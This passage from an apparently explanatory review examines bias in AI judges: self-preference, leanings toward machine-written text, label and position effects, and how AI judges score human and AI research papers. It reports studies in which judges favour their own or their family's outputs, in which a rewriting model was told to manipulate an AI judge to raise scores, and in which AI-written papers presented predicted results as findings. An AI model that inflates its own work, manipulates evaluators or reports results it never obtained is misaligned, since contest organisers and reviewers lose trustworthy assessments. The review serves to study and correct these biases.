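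Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy on four judges that strongly favoured their own answers. Each judge chose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen on most of these criteria won. This reduced the favouritism by 31.5% on average. Asking judges for their reasoning before the verdict sometimes increased it slightly.

### The writer-by-judge table

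Another approach compares different judges' verdicts on the same text. If Claude rates an answer by Claude higher than other judges do, the quality of the answer can't explain the difference. But Claude may simply favour AI text in general more than the other judges do. When the same models both write and judge, a table of each judge's verdicts on each writer can be used to correct for both answer quality and this general preference.

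Each cell in the table below gives the share of trials in which the judge chose the model's text over human text. The figures are invented.

| Writer | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **0.90** | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Model B | 0.75 | **0.73** | 0.65 |
| Model C | 0.63 | 0.58 | **0.56** |

On average, the judges chose their own model's text 73% of the time (the diagonal cells, in bold) and other models' text 70% of the time (the other six cells), so the own-model premium is 3 percentage points. Judge A appears to favour itself much more than this, since it chose its own model's text 90% of the time and the other models' 75% and 63%. But every judge chose Model A's text most often, and Judge A chose AI text more often than the other judges did, whichever model wrote it. Judge C appears to favour other models over its own, but every judge chose Model C's text least often.

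The premium comes from the model

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j] + e_ij

where y_ij is the share for writer i and judge j, and μ is the general level. The writer effect a_i captures how much all judges like a model's text, and the judge effect b_j captures how readily a judge chooses AI text. The premium γ applies only when writer and judge are the same model. In a complete table, every writer and every judge has exactly one cell on the diagonal, so the writer and judge effects cancel and γ equals the difference between the two averages. A shared machine-text preference raises all the cells alike and cancels too.

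Żatuchin applied this method to the five models in the Laurito data on AI and human descriptions.

| Texts | Diagonal average | Average of other cells | Own-model premium | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 | −0.026 to 0.053 |
| Abstracts | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | −0.046 to 0.027 |
| Films | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 | −0.013 to 0.121 |
| All three | | | +0.019 | −0.008 to 0.046 |

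Żatuchin used a permutation test to see whether chance could explain the premiums. If a judge's identity makes no difference, it shouldn't matter which judge counts as each writer's "own". There are 120 ways to pair five judges with five writers, and the test computes the premium for each. For the pooled data, 17 pairings gave a premium at least as large as the real one, so p is 0.14. For films, eight pairings did, so p is 0.07.

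A null result is informative only if the study could have found an effect. Żatuchin estimates by simulation that the pooled test had an 80% chance of detecting a premium of 0.034 and a 97% chance of detecting 0.05. It could easily have missed a premium of one or two points. More trials would help little, because the cells vary for reasons that repetition does not remove. Adding models would help a great deal. With 200 trials per cell, the estimated chance of detecting a premium of 0.05 in a single dataset rises from 66% with five models to 86% with eight.

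Ignoring this variation between cells would reverse the conclusion. When Żatuchin treated each trial as the unit of analysis, the pooled premium was almost four standard errors from zero. But the shares varied about four times as much between cells as random sampling of trials would predict, so this analysis overstated the precision of the estimate.

Position bias, which decided many of the verdicts in these data, can also distort estimates of favouritism. Llama 3.1 70B appeared biased against its own product descriptions, choosing them only 63% of the time, about 20 points less often than it chose other models'. But position had decided 72% of its verdicts on its own text and 26% of those on the others. Among the items where it gave the same verdict in both orders, it chose its own text 83% of the time, two points more than the others'. Mixtral 8x22B appeared to favour its own text by 12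 points, but that lead vanished under the same restriction. Removing the position-decided items left the own-model contrast almost unchanged on average across the four rows that Żatuchin could check.

Żatuchin declares a business interest in whether models share one taste. He runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. The data are public and the calculation is simple, so others can check the result. The more serious limit is that all five models date from 2024 or earlier.

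The same method gave a premium of 0.148 on data from a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, in which four models answered questions using one retrieved passage and one AI-written passage. A model's own passage also reflected what it had learned in training. The larger premium may therefore come from agreement with the content rather than a preference for the prose, although models from the same family showed a similar effect.

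### Evidence from human scores and rubrics

Spiliopoulou and colleagues relied on human ratings to find that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained raters scored each answer on up to six qualities, such as completeness and factual accuracy. The preference was small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1, but it could reverse the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the gap between them was about the same size.

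Errors in the human ratings could produce part of this effect. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest models in the study. If their answers were truly 0.04 better than the rest and the human ratings reflected only half of that, a judge whose scores reflected the full difference would appear to favour them by 0.02. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variable ratings can inflate their estimates. They repeated the analysis with quality scores from AI judges outside each family and got similar results, so rating error is less likely to explain the whole effect.

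In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges that mark each criterion as pass or fail. They measured how often a judge passes an answer on criteria that the answer actually fails. The self-preference ratio divides this rate for the judge's own answers by the average rate for unrelated models' answers, so a value of 1 means no preference.

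On programming problems, where each criterion was a test that the code had to pass, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B (an open model also from OpenAI), and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's ratio was high even though 97% of its verdicts were correct, because its remaining mistakes were heavily concentrated on its own code.

GPT-5's failures might be subtle ones that any judge would miss, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had marked them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the groups where it could be calculated, but GPT-oss-120B's fell to 1.1 among the programs that were hardest to mark. Unlike Roytburg and colleagues, they didn't match wrong answers to the same problem, so GPT-5 may have been repeating the misunderstanding that caused the bug. The practical consequence is the same either way, and an organiser can avoid it by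 running the code.

The effect was much weaker for simple instructions such as "use no commas", where only two of the 12 judges had a ratio significantly above 1. On the same instructions, Pombal and colleagues found less self-preference when judges scored answers one at a time or by rubric than when they compared them in pairs. An organiser who can't avoid using a contestant's model as judge therefore has some reason to prefer a rubric.

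Pombal and colleagues also tested HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria that often require judgement. GPT-5 rated itself more than four points higher out of 100 than its general leniency would predict, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 extra points. But five of the 12 judges rated themselves lower than predicted. The reference was a majority vote of five AI judges, not of physicians, so these figures show how far each judge departed from an AI consensus.

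### Accepting corrections to one's own work

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) looked for the bias in how a model responds to corrections. A model wrote a draft that broke an instruction, and a program confirmed that a proposed edit would fix the error without breaking anything else. The model then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from another family made the same decision in a new conversation.

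Across 85 drafts from four mid-tier models, the models rejected 15.3% of the good edits to their own drafts, while outside models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7), so there was no sign that models defend their own drafts. Guey and Bougault caution that the study could have missed effects below about 13 points. The outside models' rejection rates also ranged from 9% to 44%, and these differences in strictness could hide an effect of authorship. Accepting a small correction is a different task from choosing a winner, so the result is only weak evidence that a judge would treat its own model's work fairly in a contest.

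### Which settings show own-model preference

The best evidence that AI judges favour their own model comes from strong models judging their own mistakes in mathematics, factual questions and code. Favouritism in these areas is also the easiest to avoid, because a program can usually check the answer.

For open-ended answers, whether a judge favours or penalises its own model depends on the judge and the study's method. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured itself, while Yang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was biased against itself. The studies measured quality differently, so the two versions may differ less than these results suggest. Still, an organiser can't assume that a result for one version applies to the next.

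In the Laurito data, which cover older models, judges choosing between human and AI descriptions of the same item favoured their own model's text by at most a few points. The gap between those judges and people on GPT-4's product descriptions was 53 points. In such a contest, replacing a judge that is also competing removes a doubt about favouritism, but most of the disadvantage to the human side would probably remain.

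## How AI judges score human and AI research papers and ideas

Research papers are harder to test than product descriptions, because two papers on the same topic differ in substance as well as style.

### A simulated conference

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated the review process of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. The study took 100 human-written submissions, ten on each of ten topics, and had an AI system use each submission's keywords to write a competing paper on the same subject.

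The system searched the literature, ranked candidate ideas and planned an experiment. It then predicted the results instead of running the experiment, and drafted the paper section by section in the conference's template. DeepSeek-R1 generated the ideas and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the text.

DeepSeek-R1 was also the AI judge. It played three reviewers, who each scored the paper from 1 to 10, read a simulated author reply and then scored the paper again. It then played an area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the other reviews and adds a score. The simulation accepted a paper if the average of these seven scores was at least 6.

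| | Human papers | AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Wins against the paper with the same keywords | 26% | 66% |
| Acceptance rate | 49% | 78% |

The other 8% of comparisons were ties. The average scores differ by only 0.28 points, but the acceptance rates differ by 29 percentage points because so many papers scored close to 6. A small lean in scores can therefore have a large effect when an organiser uses a cut-off.

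DeepSeek-V3 then revised the rejected papers over further rounds in response to the judge's comments. The simulation had accepted every AI paper by the third round, but it was still rejecting 5% of the human papers after five revisions.

DeepSeek models wrote the AI papers and also judged them, but judges from other model families scored the AI papers higher too. On three of the topics, GPT-4o's gap was 0.18 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's was 0.35, compared with 0.26 for DeepSeek-R1. This makes it less likely that the gap comes only from DeepSeek models favoring their own family's writing. Either the judges share a preference for machine-written text or the AI papers were better.

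### The human check

To find out which, Li and colleagues showed people the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps. In these pairs, the AI papers averaged 6.5 and the human papers 5.68. Two people judged each pair without knowing who wrote which paper. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the AI paper in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

Those percentages correspond to 17, 10 and 3 of 30 judgements. If people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10 would occur about a quarter of the time, so the check doesn't establish that people prefer the human papers. It is stronger evidence that people don't share the AI judge's preference for AI papers. The AI papers won 72% of the judge's decisive comparisons across all 100 pairs, but only 37% of people's decisive comparisons on these 15 pairs.

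The choice of pairs exaggerates this contrast, because any judge makes random errors and the largest gaps tend to be those where the errors happened to favour the winner. A random sample of pairs would have given a fairer estimate. Three of the 13 annotators were also co-authors of the study, and six had never reviewed a paper. However, Li and colleagues removed the figures and appendices from the human papers to hide authorship, which may have made those papers less convincing and so reduced the contrast.

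A more basic problem is that the AI papers' results were predictions. A writer can make predicted results support a paper's argument as neatly as they like, whereas a real experiment can fail or give unclear results. The AI judge read only the text, so it couldn't tell predicted results from real ones. Its preference for these papers is alarming for a conference that might receive similar ones, but it doesn't show how the judge would score AI papers that report real experiments.

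### Rewriting the same research

Rewriting a paper without changing the research gives a cleaner test of style. Li and colleagues had an AI model polish human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content the same. The average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 once the model had polished 40% of the text, an increase almost as large as the gap between human and AI papers. Before polishing, these papers scored below the average for all the human papers. If Li and colleagues chose them for their low scores, their average would probably have risen somewhat on a second review even without polishing. But that wouldn't explain why scores also rose with the share of text polished.

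Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, ran a larger test on 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. They gave a GPT model each paper's source file and an AI review of it, and the model rewrote the paper in a single pass with no human checking. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents. They tested 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models and three AI judges. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a ten-point scale, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination.

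The changes were mostly stylistic. The rewritten papers had more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and more emphatic words, such as "robust" and "consistent". But some edits added interpretations that the experiments didn't support.

The increase tended to be larger with GPT judges than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Baumann and colleagues see this as consistent with self-preference, since GPT models rewrote the papers. But GPT judges may react more strongly to any rewrite, and testing that would require a Claude model to rewrite the papers too.

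The rewrites may have made the papers better. Baumann and colleagues reply that the changes were purely textual and that no author had checked them, but this doesn't fully answer the objection, because reviewers are supposed to reward clarity. Their evidence that the changes were cosmetic comes from counting words, and blind human grades of both versions would have been more convincing. The rewriting model had also seen a review by an AI judge, and one of the four prompts told it to try to manipulate the judge. The 0.45 points are therefore closer to what an author could gain by tailoring a paper to an AI judge than to the effect of machine prose alone. An AI contestant can do this tailoring automatically and with almost no effort, unlike a person writing unaided.

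Li and colleagues also looked for features that the judge might be rewarding. The AI papers were shorter than the human ones and used longer words and a more varied vocabulary, and each of these features correlated with higher scores. The correlations were weak, at most 0.28 in absolute value. They also covered human and AI papers together, so any feature more common in AI papers would correlate with the score even if the judge ignored it.

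### Critical topics

The human papers that were repeatedly rejected in the simulation were disproportionately about problems, such as bias, risk, adversarial attacks and the limitations of AI models. Li and colleagues counted words such as "failure", "threat" and "bias" in the abstracts. Human papers with more of these words scored lower, while AI papers with more of them scored higher. The AI abstracts remained positive in tone however many of these words they contained. Li and colleagues conclude that AI judges penalise negative framing of critical topics.

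This evidence is weaker than the evidence on style. Only a few papers never got in, and their real ICLR reviewers had given them only about 5 out of 10, although the real conference accepted one. Critical papers may also have had other weaknesses. Rewriting the same abstract in a more positive tone and scoring both versions would test the explanation directly. An organiser whose contest covers AI safety or fairness has good reason to run that test first.

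### Agreement among AI judges

The same rewrites raised scores from several judges, which suggests that the judges have similar preferences. Baumann and colleagues found that AI judges' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores.

Agreement among AI judges could mean that they all detect the same real quality. But then they should also agree fairly well with people. If AI judges and human reviewers measure the same quality with independent errors, the expected correlation between them is

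√(r_A × r_H)

where r_A is the correlation between two AI judges and r_H is the reliability of the human scores. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, estimate r_H from the previous year's ICLR submissions. It is 0.33 for a single reviewer and 0.66 for the average of a paper's reviewers, of whom there are usually about four. The expected correlation is therefore

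√(0.49 × 0.33) = 0.40 or √(0.49 × 0.66) = 0.57

The observed figure of 0.15 is well below both. It is imprecise because it comes from only 60 papers, but the upper end of its 95% interval is about 0.39. Much of what the AI judges agree on is therefore something human reviewers do not score. It could be a merit that people overlook, but if it is a mistake, averaging several AI judges won't remove it.

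Li and colleagues had reported a much better correlation with human scores, of 0.50. Their test used 50 rejected papers with human scores of 1 to 4 and 50 accepted papers with scores of 6 to 9, so it left out borderline cases. Huang and Zhou show how much the choice of papers can matter. When GPT-4o-mini scored papers from their abstracts, its rank correlation with human scores was 0.42 on a sample spread across the full range of quality, but 0.20 on all 11,513 scored submissions to ICLR 2025. Comparing two good entries is more like the harder test on all the submissions.

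The text of AI reviews is also repetitive. Baumann and colleagues measured how similar reviews were in wording and content on a scale where 1 means identical. AI reviews of the same paper averaged 0.88, compared with 0.81 for human reviews. GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers averaged 0.65, compared with 0.47 for human reviews. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers. The difference in similarity was much smaller among 75,800 real ICLR 2026 reviews, where a detector labelled 21% as AI-generated. Reviews of different papers averaged 0.486 if they were fully AI-generated and 0.467 otherwise.

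Baumann and colleagues also compared how well human and AI reviews predicted the conference's decisions on 8,015 papers that had received both. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time, counting ties as half. This comparison somewhat favours the human reviewers, because their scores help determine the decisions.

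### Severity and the missing comparison group

AI judges can rank papers similarly and still differ greatly in how generously they score. Every paper at Agents4Science, an October 2025 conference, had an AI system as its main author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that three AI judges, given the same instructions, scored the 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers whose average AI score was at least 4.

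| AI judge | Average score, 253 papers | Average distance from human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini called one submission "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only favourable results. Scores from different judges still correlated at 0.48 on average, so a large part of the disagreement was about how harshly to mark.

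The gaps between AI and human scores need careful interpretation because the experts saw only papers that the AI judges had already rated highly, and some of those papers had scored well by luck. AI scores for papers chosen this way will tend to be too high, which makes a harsh judge look more accurate than it would on a random sample.

None of these figures can show bias against human authors, because the conference had no human-written papers for comparison. If Gemini added one point to every paper and another judge added one point only to AI papers, both would raise the scores of these 253 submissions by the same amount. General leniency cancels out of G in the score equation, but G can't be calculated without scores for human-written papers.

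The closest thing to a test is the authors' reports of how much of the work AI did. AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers, so the selection process didn't reward greater AI involvement. But human experts had a say in the decisions, and the papers with more AI involvement may have been worse.

A judge's severity matters when different judges score different entries, or when a paper must reach a fixed mark. In Huang and Zhou's sample of 232 papers, GPT-4o-mini scored 2.1 points higher than human reviewers on average. It failed only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers scored below the cut-off of 6. Across all 11,513 submissions, moving the cut-off so that the correct proportion of papers failed brought the model's decisions closer to the human ones without changing its ranking. But those decisions were still less accurate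 than rejecting every paper.

### Evidence against a general lean

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) looked for favouritism in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text came from an AI model, and counted a text as AI-assisted if the share was above 15%. At ICLR, scores in AI-assisted reviews were higher than those in human reviews by 0.25 points for human papers and 0.63 points for AI-assisted papers.

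Most of the apparent favouritism, a difference of 0.38 points, disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper. Among 10,945 papers with both kinds of review, the difference fell to 0.10 points and was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. AI-assisted reviews were lenient toward weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak, making up 6.2% of the lowest quality group and 2.2% of the highest. Sharma and colleagues found no significant sign of favouritism within groups of similar quality, but each group contained only 29 to 173 AI-assisted papers, so modest favouritism could have gone undetected.

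People were responsible for those reviews, even if an AI model helped write them, so Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o review several hundred papers by itself. Nearly all its average scores fell between 6 and 7, whatever the paper's quality. It scored AI-assisted papers more generously across all ICLR submissions, but not among accepted papers at any of the three conferences.

A judge that gives everything nearly the same score helps the weaker side by shrinking the gap in scores, but this alone can't put the weaker side ahead. In *LLM-REVal*, the AI papers scored higher than the human ones, so there must be another explanation: either the judging was biased toward AI papers or the AI papers were better.

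Economics papers provide a different kind of counter-evidence. For *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 papers from ranked journals and 100 from unranked ones, and had six AI models write 120 fake papers. Four AI judges, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated each paper's suitability for a top journal from 1 to 6. They rated papers from better journals higher, even though the text didn't identify the journal or the authors. Most judges rated the fakes about the same as or slightly below papers from the lowest-ranked quarter of the ranked journals.

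This rules out a bias so strong that the judges prefer AI text to any human paper, but it doesn't show that they are fair when quality is equal. Most judges rated the fake studies close to papers that had passed peer review. GPT-4o mini rated them higher still, with a regression coefficient of about +0.5. The baseline was the top quarter of journals, so taken literally, this coefficient places the fakes above papers from leading journals.

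The figures also depend heavily on an adjustment for length. The fakes averaged 1,427 words, compared with 12,335 across all the papers. The judges favoured longer papers up to about 23,000 words, so the regression estimates how the fakes would have scored at a more typical length. That estimate is uncertain because probably few human papers were as short as the fakes.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also tested whether an author's name changes the judge's score. Across 330 papers, GPT-4o mini scored the same text 0.39 points higher under the name of a leading male economist than with no name. Random names made no detectable difference. A contest that leaves names on the entries could favour a famous human entrant, even if the judge tends to score machine prose higher.

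Newer judges seem to score human papers more sensibly. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions. A third were rejected, a third accepted as posters, and a third accepted as talks, which the conference reserves for its strongest papers. All three judges scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored rejected papers and posters about as severely as people did, so AI judges don't always inflate scores.

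None of the three judges distinguished talks from posters, although human reviewers clearly did, with median scores of 6.5 for talks and 5.33 for posters. This is a concern when strong entries compete, because a judge that can't distinguish their quality may decide on style or position instead. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez didn't compare human with AI authors, so their results are about the judges' competence, not about whether they prefer machine-written text.

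### Research ideas

A proposal has no results to check, so its judge must predict whether the idea would work. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) collected 70 one-page proposals from student teams, some of which had worked with AI. A human panel scored the two groups almost equally, while GPT-4.1 gave higher scores to the AI-assisted proposals. The physics contest showed the same split, but AI models had written the whole plan in that case. Among the student proposals, the gap was widest on "broad applicability". Only one of the 20 research questions had proposals from both groups, so GPT-4.1 may simply have thought that the AI-assisted teams' questions were more broadly useful than the panel did.

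*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI judges predict experts' choices between two proposals. AI systems wrote all the proposals from the same background literature, and 105 computer science researchers made more than 6,000 blind pairwise comparisons. On overall quality, the 14 AI judges matched the experts between 59.5% (GPT-4o) and 72.6% (Gemini 3 Pro) of the time, with ties counted as half. Random guessing would score about 51%.

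Chen, Zhao and colleagues conclude that AI judges can't reliably reproduce expert preferences. But the experts agreed with one another only 56.8% of the time, which limits how well any judge could do. Suppose that, on a given pair, each expert independently prefers the better proposal with probability q. Ignoring ties, two experts then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

If q is the same for every pair, agreement of 56.8% implies that q is about 0.68. A judge that always chose the better proposal would match a randomly chosen expert only 68% of the time, and less often if q varied between pairs. Gemini's 72.6% is above this rough ceiling, probably because ties complicate both measures. The AI judges' modest scores may therefore reflect disagreement among experts as much as poor judgement.

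The same applies to feasibility, where AI judges did worst, at 54.9% to 64.6%. Expert agreement was also lowest there, at 53.8%, which puts the ceiling at about 64%. Most judges were still well below that, so they are probably somewhat weak at assessing whether a plan would work. No person wrote any of the proposals, so these results can't show whether the judges prefer AI work to human work.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI proposals with human work using human reviewers instead of an AI judge. Six AI models wrote proposals using only literature published up to the end of 2025, and the human work consisted of papers published in 2026. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 documents of each kind without being told the source. On average, they rated the AI proposals 38.5 out of 100 overall and the human papers 49.5.

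The gap was only 4 points for presentation but 20 points for expected success, so a judge that is easily impressed by presentation would miss most of what the reviewers disliked. The reviewers were most doubtful about AI proposals whose ideas matched no 2026 paper, so they didn't regard these as good ideas that researchers had overlooked. However, the human papers had an advantage because they came from completed research, while nobody had tried the AI proposals. Several of the six models were also small, and the best, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 46.9, close to the human average.

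Blinding also worked poorly. Reviewers correctly labelled the AI proposals as AI-generated in 86% of reviews, but they also mislabelled human papers as AI-generated in 39%. If they marked down work they thought was AI-generated, part of the 11-point gap is a bias against AI. An AI judge that scored the two groups equally might then look biased toward AI only because the human panel was biased against it. A first test for this bias would be to compare the ratings of human papers that reviewers mistook for AI work with those of the other human papers, though reviewers may also be quicker to suspect AI when a paper is weak.

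## Hiding authorship from an AI judge

Blinding usually means removing names, but other clues can also reveal authorship. In the physics contest run by Liu and colleagues, the human reviewers recognised most of the AI plans without names, and the best AI judges did even better. An organiser therefore has to decide what else to hide. Wording, layout and choice of content can all reveal the author, but they are also part of what the judge is supposed to assess.

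### Labels

The easiest clue to remove is a label, meaning anything outside the text that indicates who wrote it, such as a name, a file name or a phrase in the prompt. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues tested two plain labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". Ten models each picked sets of 20 story elements from a shared list of 200 ready-made sentences, then judged the sets on a seven-point scale. The models wrote no prose themselves, so style couldn't reveal which model had picked a set.

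For each judge, Chae and colleagues made 40 pairs, some with sets in common, by matching one of the judge's own sets with another model's set that it had scored almost equally without knowing who wrote them. The judge then scored every set both labelled as its own and labelled as another model's. The same set scored 0.43 points higher on average when labelled as the judge's own, and whether that label was true made no detectable difference. Compared with its blind scores, Claude Opus 4.7 scored sets labelled as its own 0.28 points higher, while GPT-5.5 scored sets labelled as another model's 0.34 points lower.

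The labels also affected scores for 90 AI-written research proposals that a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. An organiser is unlikely to tell a judge that an entry is its own. But if a model judges entries in the same conversation in which it wrote one, it can see which is its own, so each judgement should take place in a new conversation.

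Labels that distinguish human from AI work can have a larger effect, and it works against the AI. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used 30 passages from the English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version in each style. Then 556 people and 13 AI judges chose which of the two passages matched the style better. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's.

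| Labels shown | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved the AI judges by 34 points and people by 14. The AI judges shifted by a similar amount when the labels were only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's name doesn't explain the effect. If a judge favors AI prose, an "AI" label may bias it in the opposite direction. A contest with labels could then give an even result only because the two biases cancel.

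Without labels, the AI judges chose GPT-4's version slightly less often than people did, so this experiment shows no preference for machine text. That result may be specific to this task, because the judges were matching a named style instead of picking the better text, and they may have remembered Queneau's book from training.

Removing authorship labels leaves other biases in place. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, three current AI judges scored 90 AI-written texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower on a ten-point scale when the file name credited an AI model instead of a person. Even with a neutral file name, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored texts from their own families 0.34 and 0.55 points higher than the rest of their scores predicted, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own family's texts 0.28 points lower. Because the neutral file name didn't identify the author, something in the texts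 must have produced these differences.

### Predictable wording

One candidate is how predictable the wording is to the judge. The usual measure is perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each token, which is a word or part of a word, given everything before it. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives the four words "The results are robust" probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. Their product is 0.001, so the perplexity is 1,000^(1/4), or about 5.6. This is equivalent to an average uncertainty of 5.6 equally likely choices per word. Replacing "robust" with "lumpy", which has a probability of 0.0001, raises the perplexity to about 32. In a text of 400 words, the same substitution would raise it by less than 2%, so the perplexity of a whole document reflects the author's habits throughout.

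*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) used 33,000 chatbot conversations in which a person had compared two models' answers. The researchers calculated how predictable each answer was to each of six open models, then had those models judge the answers and compared their verdicts with the human ones. Four of the six judges favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For most of the judges, this preference was about equally strong whether or not one of the answers was their own. Judges could therefore favour their own answers because they find them more predictable.

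A preference for predictable text could also explain why AI judges favor machine text. Models trained on similar data can probably predict one another's prose better than a person's, so they would all favor machine text. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no human-written answers.

Of the eight judges tested for own-model preference, GPT-4 showed the most. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% when they preferred the other one. But the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity aren't available for GPT-4, so predictability remains untested as an explanation for this judge. The experiments also didn't change an answer's predictability while keeping everything else the same. More predictable answers may also be longer or more conventional in content, and the judges may have been responding to those traits instead.

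### Rewriting both entries in one style

If judges favour familiar wording, giving both entries the same style should reduce the bias. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tested this in contests between AI models. To separate bias from quality, they had three models from outside the contest compare the same answers and used the majority verdict as the "gold" judgement. Their bias score is

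bias = win share the judge gives its own answers − win share the gold judges give those answers

For example, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own answers a win share of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B's. The gold judges gave Qwen 54.5%, so its bias score is −2.2 points. Using Llama's judgements as the reference instead would make Qwen look slightly biased toward itself, because Llama gave Qwen 50.0%. In a check on 100 pairs of answers, human annotators agreed with the gold judgement 74% of the time.

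DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote both models' answers in the same style, either "attractive" or "humorous". Chen, Wang and colleagues dropped DeepSeek-V3 from the gold judges for this test. The table shows the bias scores in percentage points.

| Judge | Shared style | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
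| Qwen2.5 72B | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The bias shrank by 30% to 61% but didn't disappear. The two larger judges had little bias to begin with, and a win share measured on 500 pairs has a margin of error of about four points, so their improvements could easily be due to chance. The clearest reduction was in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model without the usual training in following instructions. Some of its bias score may reflect generally poor judgement, the problem Roytburg and colleagues found in many measurements of own-model preference.

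The method also can't show how rewriting would affect a human entrant, because the gold judges are AI models and the subtraction cancels any preference for machine text that they share with the judge. AI polishing raised the scores of human research papers in the studies by Li and Baumann and their colleagues, so rewriting every entry could help the human side by making its prose more machine-like.

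Much smaller changes can also reduce own-model preference. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) studied questions about long stories and articles, using those that the judge had answered wrongly and a rival correctly. A third model replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms. Kimi K2 then chose the correct answer 32.2% of the time, up from 28.8%, and Mistral Small 24B did so 33.5% of the time, up from 26.8%. In a blind check of 500 examples, human raters found no difference in quality between the original and altered explanations.

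Mahbub and Feng expected a fuller disguise to work better, so they had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer in the judge's own style. This made the judge more likely to choose its own answer when that answer was wrong. They suggest that once the styles matched, the judge picked the answer it agreed with. Alternatively, the judge may have paraphrased answers badly when it thought they were wrong. Either way, the judge shouldn't do the rewriting. The synonym test is also unsuitable for a contest, because it altered only the judge's own answers, and an organiser has to treat all entries alike.

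Rewriting can also change how confident a text sounds. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write more and less confident versions of 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, and instructed it to preserve the scientific content. Words that express caution, such as "may" and "appears", occurred 13.6 times per 1,000 words in the less confident versions and 0.8 times in the more confident ones. AI judges consistently favoured the more confident versions.

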